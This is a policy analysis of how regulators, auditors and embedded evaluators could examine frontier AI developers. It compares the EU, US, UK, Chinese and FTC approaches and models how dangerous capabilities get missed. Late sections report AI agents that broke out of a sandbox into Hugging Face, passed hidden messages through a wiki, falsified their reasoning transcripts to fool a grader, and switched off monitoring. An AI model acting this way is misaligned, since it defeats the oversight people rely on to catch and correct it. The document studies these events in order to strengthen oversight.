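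Regulators usually respond by rotating examiners, moving them out of the company's offices and making them wait before they can work for it. Wills suggests rotation at least every five years and a wait of several years. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that federal employees' salaries bunch just below the level at which such waiting periods begin, which suggests that some employees would give up a raise to avoid them. For AI, a long wait could also discourage the best applicants, because it would keep them out of most of the jobs they are trained for.

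Wills also recommends horizontal examinations, in which officials examine one subject at several companies. These would suit AI well. An examiner who has spent two years at one developer might consider its biology tests thorough, but a colleague who compares five developers' tests can see which are the easiest. Few studies have measured how much horizontal examinations reduce capture.

### Auditors whom the company pays

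Governments that lack examiners often require companies to hire private auditors. An auditor who needs repeat business has a reason to please the client, and researchers have measured how much this incentive can affect audits.

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where economists also ran the trial of government inspectors. Highly polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. For about half of a sample of 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They also sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements (back-checking). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

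Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

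Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that did not choose or pay them. The incentives therefore mattered more than the auditors' competence or character. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so nobody can tell from the trial whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks mattered most.

A regulator could back-check AI evaluators by repeating some of their tests. If an evaluator had wrongly passed a model on *k* tests and officials repeated one test in five at random, the chance that they would repeat at least one of the wrong ones is:

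1 − 0.8ᵏ

This comes to 67 percent for five wrong results and 89 percent for ten. Officials would also need repeated tests to give a clear answer, which is harder with a model than with a chimney because a model can respond differently each time. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

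### Facebook's clean report

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on a private assessor to check Facebook's privacy practices. Under a 2012 order, Facebook had to obtain an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. It chose the accounting firm PwC, with the FTC's approval, and paid for the work.

One of PwC's assessments covered February 2015 to February 2017. In December 2015, Facebook learned from press reports that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that the firm might have obtained data on up to 87 million people. PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively throughout the two years. The public learned the scale of the problem from journalists in March 2018.

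PwC may have done the assessment it was asked to do. An assessor who checks whether a company follows its own privacy program can give the company good marks even if the program does little to stop app developers from misusing data. The California and New York AI laws create a similar risk because AI developers have to follow frameworks they wrote themselves.

The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and tightened the rules for its outside assessments. Facebook still pays the assessor, but the FTC can now remove the assessor as well as approve it. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, which must gather and test evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say.

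### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. These embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.

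Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, explains why that can be too late. By then, the company may have used the model internally for some time, and a misaligned model could have interfered with its successor's training. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. And a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo argues that testing finished models could not have caught the behavior that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument is sound regardless of who does the job.

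Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share alone, about $200 million a year, would employ 200 engineers at Thomas's estimate of their cost, and no agency has an examination budget that large for a single AI developer.

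Anthropic conceded that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It also said publicly that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In October, Anthropic gave office space, equipment and access to internal tools to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and describes early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, meaning they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

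Accenture's position is awkward by that standard. Anthropic pays Accenture, which also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on any one client, but the people at Faculty who do the work may be more worried about losing the contract.

Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it could require redactions, as EconoTimes stressed. The first major report showed how much the redactions matter.

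METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders would have benefited from seeing it.

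Bank examiners also keep their findings confidential, and the public sees even less of their work than of METR's. But other officials in the same agency can read an examiner's findings, overrule her or order the bank to act. METR's six evaluators may know that a risk is serious and have no one in authority they can tell.

OpenAI has published its own principles for third-party assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the companies' commitments but warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For instance, if a developer claimed to monitor every internal use of a model, evaluators could look for unmonitored uses. Testing specific claims would make it harder to write a vague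 favorable report, but the developer would still have some control if it chose the claims.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

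1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

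The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. The signatories left open whether governments should eventually turn it into law.

The structure resembles how a listed company handles its accounts, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But US firms that audit listed companies must follow detailed independence rules, and a separate oversight board inspects their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may assess an AI developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under the accord, an assessor could help design a developer's safeguards and then approve them, or agree to leave the biggest risk out of the review.

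Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter qualifications. Her criticism is still persuasive, especially given the Facebook case. A developer could comply with the accord by hiring specialists for a year or by paying someone to read its policies for a week.

### Laws that would make examination compulsory

In November, Amodei (2026) went beyond voluntary commitments in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace frontier development more generally. One weakness of the present arrangement is that Anthropic could end it, and a legal duty to accept embedded evaluators would remove that weakness.

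Others want the industry to set up its own regulator under government supervision. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Google and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, have each proposed an AI version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another, which would report to the SEC.

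Thomas specifies details that these proposals mostly leave open. Every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to follow the body's rules. The body's enforcement staff would examine developers throughout a model's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. A developer could appeal a finding to the body's board, then to the government supervisor, and finally to federal court.

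The board would have two or three more independent members than industry members. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Funding would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw it. Thomas also argues that a private board would be harder for a president to control than an agency, now that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

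One objection is that the industry would capture its own regulator. Thomas replies that developers want their rivals examined, and that a supervisor able to write and enforce rules directly would keep the regulator active. Competition would probably help prevent capture when a rule burdens one company more than another. It would help much less with a rule that burdens them all, such as a long delay before each release.

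A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's investment fraud despite several warnings, partly because they doubted that FINRA had jurisdiction over the product involved. But the SEC, a government agency, also missed Bernard Madoff's larger fraud despite detailed warnings.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would use government examiners instead. Its example is Unicorn AI, a fictional developer that has to accept a standing team of 10 to 12 federal examiners. They read its test results and safety reports, meet its safety staff and learn which of its tests are thorough. If a test that used to take six weeks suddenly takes two, they can ask why.

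A separate team of specialists tests each new model before Unicorn uses it internally and again before release. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before internal use, and the specialists normally have 30 days for their tests. They test a version without the usual safeguards, using tools the company has never seen. In the story, they find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests suggested. Unicorn has seven days to respond to the findings letter and cannot use the model internally until it has dealt with the problem.

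The story shows why examiners and testers need different skills. The resident team knows the company best, but specialists find the dangerous ability, using tools that Unicorn's own testers lack. The story is not evidence that the plan would work, because a fictional examination is bound to go well. Unicorn is the twelfth developer in the scheme, and twelve teams of this size would take 120 to 144 examiners, not counting testers.

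### The designs compared

| Design | Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the examiner | Access | Power to compel | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic chooses them, pays at least Accenture and can end the arrangement | Similar to an employee's | None | METR publishes its conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence |
| White House accord | Left largely to each developer | Enough to assess the controls; no detailed standard | None; a board committee oversees fixes | Reports go to the board committee |
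| Amodei's principles | The law would require evaluators; the details are still an early outline | Embedded in the company | A legal duty to accept evaluators | Still an early outline |
| FINRA-style body (Thomas) | A mostly independent board oversees the staff; a levy on computing pays them | The whole life of a model, including internal use | Binding rules and penalties, with appeals | Rules are public; no plan for publishing findings |
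| Federal examiners (ARI) | The government chooses them; the developer cannot refuse | Standing access to records and staff, plus separate model tests | Deadlines for responses; emergency orders in rare cases | Safety frameworks and industry totals are public; findings are not |

The designs with the most legal power are not the most open. METR has published more about one developer than ARI's proposed federal examiners would, although METR cannot make that developer do anything. A law could combine legal power with openness by letting government examiners enforce their findings and requiring that a redacted summary of each serious finding be published.

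### The charge of self-regulation

Critics regard much of this as companies policing themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formal self-regulation in response to an alarming series of safety failures, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The administration does not see this as a defect. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

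IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reports that some signatories were more modest about the accord. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it "a start", and Zuckerberg explained that it was what the whole industry could agree on. This is a fair defense of a first step, but Facebook's privacy assessments went on for years with weaknesses that nobody fixed until a scandal forced the FTC to act.

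Embedded evaluators have drawn sharper criticism. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

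Anthropic replies that embedded evaluators do not replace its own responsibility for safety and only make it easier to verify. METR was also open about its ties and the redactions, which counts in its favor because a captured evaluator would have had good reason to keep quiet about both. A government agency would have the same ties to manage, since the people who know frontier models well enough to examine them mostly know each other. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because nothing METR has done so far shows what would happen if it reported a danger and Anthropic disagreed.

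Some of the remedies tested in Gujarat would not need a new regulator. Developers could pay into a common fund, and CAISI or another body could assign evaluators from an approved list and repeat some of their tests. The assignment could not be truly random because so few organizations are qualified, and an evaluator might still hope for consulting work from the company it examined. But a developer could no longer replace an evaluator for writing an unwelcome report.

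## What examiners have asked of frontier AI developers so far

No government is known to have examined a frontier AI developer the way the Federal Reserve examines a bank. Officials have mostly sent written questions or tested models that companies agreed to share. China requires developers to pass a test of what their chatbots say. The early questions will probably also affect companies that didn't receive them. US banks built inventories of their models because examiners asked to see them, and AI developers may well organize their records around whatever officials request first.

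### A year of informal dialogue

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, its AI Office held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers to improve how they assessed and reduced systemic risks. The Commission also tells developers which documents to submit routinely, including safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents.

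In March, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an AI Office official who found some smaller developers forthcoming and larger ones hesitant to share information, even the mandatory summary of their training data. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Both accounts are plausible, since the office had no power then to make developers share information.

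The Commission still regards these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The questions and answers in the dialogues are not public, so the formal requests are the best evidence of what the AI Office wants to know.

### The first formal requests

The office sent its first requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler. News reports give later dates because the Commission disclosed the letters gradually. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, discussed them in an interview published on August 26 (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The same day, Borak (2026) reported a spokesman's figure of more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission repeated the figure on September 1 (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies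 using new AI powers*, 2026), so some accounts date the requests to September.

One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Virkkunen told Euractiv that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. These developers had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She said that some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions, but she did not say how many companies did. The figure of 30 therefore probably overstates how many developers had to answer the safety questions.

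Virkkunen listed four safety topics:

- how developers protect a model and the buildings that house it, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal it
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties under Article 55.

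All four topics concern the company's procedures. A developer could truthfully answer that outside evaluators had access to a model for two weeks without revealing what they found. Procedures are still a sensible place to start, because a small office can compare written answers much faster than it can test every model, and a developer that gives evaluators little access deserves less trust when it reports good results.

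The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. The Commission does not appear to have published the letters, so the deadlines are not public. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

Some leading developers may have received no letter in August. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had left out companies with which it was already in close contact. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that most of the letters went to companies not yet in informal talks with the office. The Commission thus chose recipients partly by whether they were already in contact with it, not only by how dangerous their models were. This rewards cooperation, but the developers with the most capable models may have answered many of the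 office's questions off the formal record.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents made informal contact look inadequate. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organizations during tests. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later, the Commission acknowledged having an incident report from the company, but its spokesman would not say when it had arrived, according to Cornelißen. The date matters because the Act requires such reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

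In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients of formal requests (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)). It is unclear when the two American companies received theirs. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates them to October. This would fit a report that the AI Office wrote to the companies only after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). But Virkkunen could have been describing the August letters, since the topics she mentioned in October (security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use) were almost the same as in August.

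The Commission had asked both companies for more information by late November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

That last question goes further than the others because it concerns the models themselves. Developers often monitor an agent by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. If that reasoning stops reliably reflecting what the agent does, a company could follow its monitoring procedure correctly and still miss the agent's attempt to escape control.

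The two companies have replied, and in early December the Commission was assessing their answers, which are not public. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The companies may have a good legal defense. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests, so lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

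By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos while this was still voluntary, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The AI Office does not appear to have used its own power to evaluate a model.

According to Inside IT, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the risks are currently concentrated in cybersecurity and that biological weapons are a more serious danger for the future. Her emphasis on cybersecurity is understandable after the summer's incidents, but officials already had a reason to ask about biology because OpenAI had applied extra biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent more than a year earlier.

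In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the AI Office to check more of what developers tell it, and the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### Who can report a developer to the AI Office

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced three complaint channels for outsiders alongside the AI Office's new powers. The channels are not all open to everyone, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* sets out who may use each one.

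Members of the public can use this form to complain about certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model, but not to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks. For example, a biologist who got alarming advice from a model could not use the form to complain that the developer had tested the model badly.

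A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the developer has breached those articles. But it has to give its name, and the developer may later be able to read the file. Few companies will want to accuse a supplier they depend on.

The whistleblower tool is the most promising way to learn about dangerous capabilities. People who work with a developer can use it to report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Employees are often the only people who know that a test went badly or that managers ignored the result. The tool works only if employees know about it and trust it. The office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received.

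### Testing before release in the United States and Britain

US and British officials began testing frontier models before the EU did, under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in August 2024. CAISI's parent agency announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and later took the announcement down without explanation, according to CIO Dive.

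The clearest public examples of the work are two reports that the US and British institutes published together in late 2024, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Both cover biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The last is relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. OpenAI's o1 solved 45 percent of the 40 hacking challenges US testers gave it, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models they tried. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are long out of date, but the reports show what officials can learn by testing a model instead of asking its developer.

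Britain's AI Security Institute has the broadest published program, covering chemical and biological misuse, hacking, loss of control and the strength of safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The success rate on tasks a model would need to master to copy itself to other computers rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried.

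The institute did not name the models behind these results, so readers cannot tell whose safeguards were weakest. Developers might share less if they expected a public ranking, but an average does little to help a customer choose between two models.

Because the agreements are voluntary, developers have a large say in which version of a model officials see and for how long. An earlier draft of President Trump's June order would have given officials up to 90 days with a model before release, but CIO Dive reports that technology executives and some of Trump's advisers considered that too long. The 30 days in the final order are enough for many automated hacking tests, but probably not for a trial of whether a model helps novices do better laboratory work, because the novices need time to do the work.

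CAISI does not need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI also examined the content of the models' answers, measuring how often they repeated Chinese government narratives.

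### China's registration tests

Under rules from 2023, China requires companies to complete a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. They must also register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical committee set out the test in a 2024 document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 with largely the same risks and pass marks.

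The test covers 31 risks in five groups. Each developer has to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for every risk:

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism and obscenity | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, including copyright | 5 | 20 | 100 |
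| Violations of other people's rights, including privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The developer can choose the topics of the other 870 questions. It then draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese history and politics, so a developer cannot pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

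Developers can run the tests themselves or hire someone to do it. They submit the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, whose officials ask the model their own questions before the file goes to Beijing. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed at first for reasons that were not very clear. It passed on the second attempt, after months of guessing and adjusting. Even with 31 listed risks and numerical pass marks, the result depended a good deal on the local officials.

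No group is devoted to biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. Questions about terrorism or national security could touch on weapons, but a developer can meet the minimums without asking any. The pass mark is also suited to offensive content. A chatbot that answers one political question in ten badly may embarrass officials, but a model that helped with one in ten requests to make a pathogen would be far more dangerous.

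The test also measures a model's responses to ordinary users, which can differ greatly from its capabilities. A model that could provide extensive information about pathogens passes if it refuses to discuss them. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

Chinese officials know about these dangers. The 2024 document urged developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it required no test questions on these abilities. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025, discusses weapons knowledge and loss of control at more length. It is guidance without pass marks, so it does not change what a company must show to register.

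### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The FTC protects consumers and has no law specific to frontier AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

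This is an investigation of possible violations, unlike a routine bank examination. The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something important to them. For example, if a company had told customers that its test agents could not reach the internet, the FTC could ask whether that was true. If the company had made no such promise, the FTC would have a harder case because it would need to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

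The FTC can compel executives to testify, while the AI Office's requests to model developers are for documents and written information. The FTC could therefore learn more about why a company released a model or ignored a warning. But its lawyers have to connect what they learn to consumers, and a dangerous model that a company uses only in its own research may have no consumers.

### Risks examined so far

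The table shows what officials are publicly known to have asked about or tested. "Unknown" means there is no public evidence either way. The table leaves out bank examiners, who ask how banks use AI, and data protection authorities, whose cases concern personal data.

| Risk | EU AI Act requests and ENISA tests | US testing (CAISI) | UK testing | China's registration tests | FTC inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
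| Biological and chemical weapons | Unknown, though developers' own reports should cover it | Biology tested | Tested | No required questions | Unknown |
| Hacking | Asked about incidents; ENISA is testing two models | Tested | Tested | No required questions | Documents reportedly sought on incidents |
| Loss of control | Asked about incidents and monitoring | Unknown | Tested | No required questions | Documents reportedly sought on incidents |
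| Automated AI research | Unknown | Related skills tested in 2024 | Related skills tested in 2024 | No required questions | Unknown |
| Manipulation | Unknown, though developers' own reports should cover it | Unknown | Persuasion studied | No separate category | Unknown |
| Privacy | Mainly left to data protection authorities | Unknown | Unknown | Tested | Documents reportedly sought |
| Copyright | Asked of more than 30 companies | Unknown | Unknown | Tested | Unknown |
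| Offensive or banned content | Unknown | Government narratives tested in Chinese models | Unknown | Tested most heavily | Unknown |

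## Where dangerous capabilities could be missed

A frontier model could have a dangerous capability without anyone in government learning of it, even if its developer is examined regularly. Officials have to ask about a risk to find it, and several other things also have to go right.

### A chain of four steps

Examiners catch a dangerous capability only if four things happen. The model has to be within their scope, and the capability has to be on the agenda for the examination. Someone then has to test for it well enough to reveal it, and the company or the regulator has to act on the result. Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeeded, so the overall chance is a product of conditional probabilities:

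P(caught) = P(in scope) × P(on the agenda, if in scope) × P(adequately tested, if on the agenda) × P(acted on, if adequately tested)

If the four probabilities were 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, their product would be about 0.30, so examiners would miss about seven in ten dangerous capabilities even though each step usually works. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

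| Step | Illustrative probability | Overall chance if this step rises by 0.1 | Overall chance if this step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 0.9 | 33.6 percent | 33.6 percent |
| On the agenda | 0.7 | 34.6 percent | 43.2 percent |
| Adequately tested | 0.6 | 35.3 percent | 50.4 percent |
| Acted on | 0.8 | 34.0 percent | 37.8 percent |

Improving testing, the weakest step, helps most. But even with perfect testing, examiners would miss about half of the dangerous capabilities. To catch 90 percent, they would need each step to succeed about 97 percent of the time.

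Improving one step can also weaken another. If a regulator adds many subjects to its manual, the chance that a given capability is on the agenda might rise from 0.7 to 0.9. But if examiners then have less time for each subject and the chance of an adequate test falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the overall chance drops slightly, to 29 percent.

Repeating the examination helps less than one might expect, because the law and the manual usually stay the same. Suppose that only testing and action vary from one examination to the next, and that they vary independently. The chance of catching the capability within *n* examinations is then:

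0.63 × (1 − 0.52ⁿ)

This comes to 46 percent after two examinations and 54 percent after three, and it never exceeds 63 percent. Even examiners who return every month will miss a capability that is outside their scope or not on their agenda.

### Models outside the scope

Sometimes a regulator's remit excludes a technology, as when US bank regulators left generative AI out of SR 26-2, their 2026 guidance on models. A company that expects no questions about a technology has less reason to keep records on it, so examiners may find few records when they start asking. An agency that excludes a technology could name the officials who will examine it in the meantime and set a date to reconsider the exclusion.

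Officials could miss a dangerous model if a single test decides which models they examine. The federal executive order's cyber benchmark, for example, could miss a specialized biology model. The remedy is to set several criteria and cover any model that meets at least one. Officials also need a way to add a model that meets none, as the European Commission can by designating a model below the AI Act's computing threshold.

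Models that a company uses only internally are harder to test for dangerous capabilities, because most outside testing takes place around a release. The model behind most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was never meant for public release. OpenAI disclosed that the model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, and that only a few staff used it, for research.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring developers to notify officials before using a model internally. This would help, but the notice might come too late. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins its timeline of the agents' unauthorized messages to one another on May 12, during a training run, when the company may not yet have had a finished model to report. Developers could instead report when they start a large training run in which a model can use tools,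 and then send regular summaries of what their monitoring flags.

### Risks missing from the agenda

A risk can be within the scope of several regulators without being a priority for any of them. AI that speeds up AI research is an example. Of the officials compared in the previous section, only the US and British testers are publicly known to have tested related skills, and this risk is not among the four named in the EU's code of practice. Reserving part of each examination for unlisted subjects would give examiners time to follow up on such a risk.

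Some risks undermine the examination itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read the transcripts for signs of cheating. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

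In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Examiners who read transcripts should therefore compare some of them with records that the agents could not have altered.

Harm can also span several companies' systems, and an examiner assigned to one of those companies would see only part of it. In July the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and escaped through flaws in Artifactory, software made by JFrog. They then used a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal as a base for the attack, and stored material in a user's account at a company that OpenAI has not named.

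Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, but it did not know which AI model the intruder had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 20, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and the companies realized that they might be investigating the same incident.

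Other developers' safeguards then slowed the investigation. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze the attack logs with Anthropic's Claude models, but safeguards that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own hardware. An examiner at Anthropic might reasonably have approved of a safeguard that blocked attack code.

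To narrow this gap, one office could receive incident reports from both victims and developers and look for matches. It could also arrange in advance for verified investigators to use models without the usual restrictions.

### Good paperwork and misleading tests

Examiners may find good procedures at a company and still overlook a model that they do not cover. Before the break-in, OpenAI was automatically monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its frontier training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents. It had not switched the monitors on for the tests in which the incident occurred, though they worked well when it later tried them on records of the incident.

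If an examiner had asked OpenAI in June whether it monitored its agents, the company could have truthfully described an impressive system and shown that it had tested the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran. The examiner would have learned more by asking for a list of everything then running and the safeguards that applied to each item. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

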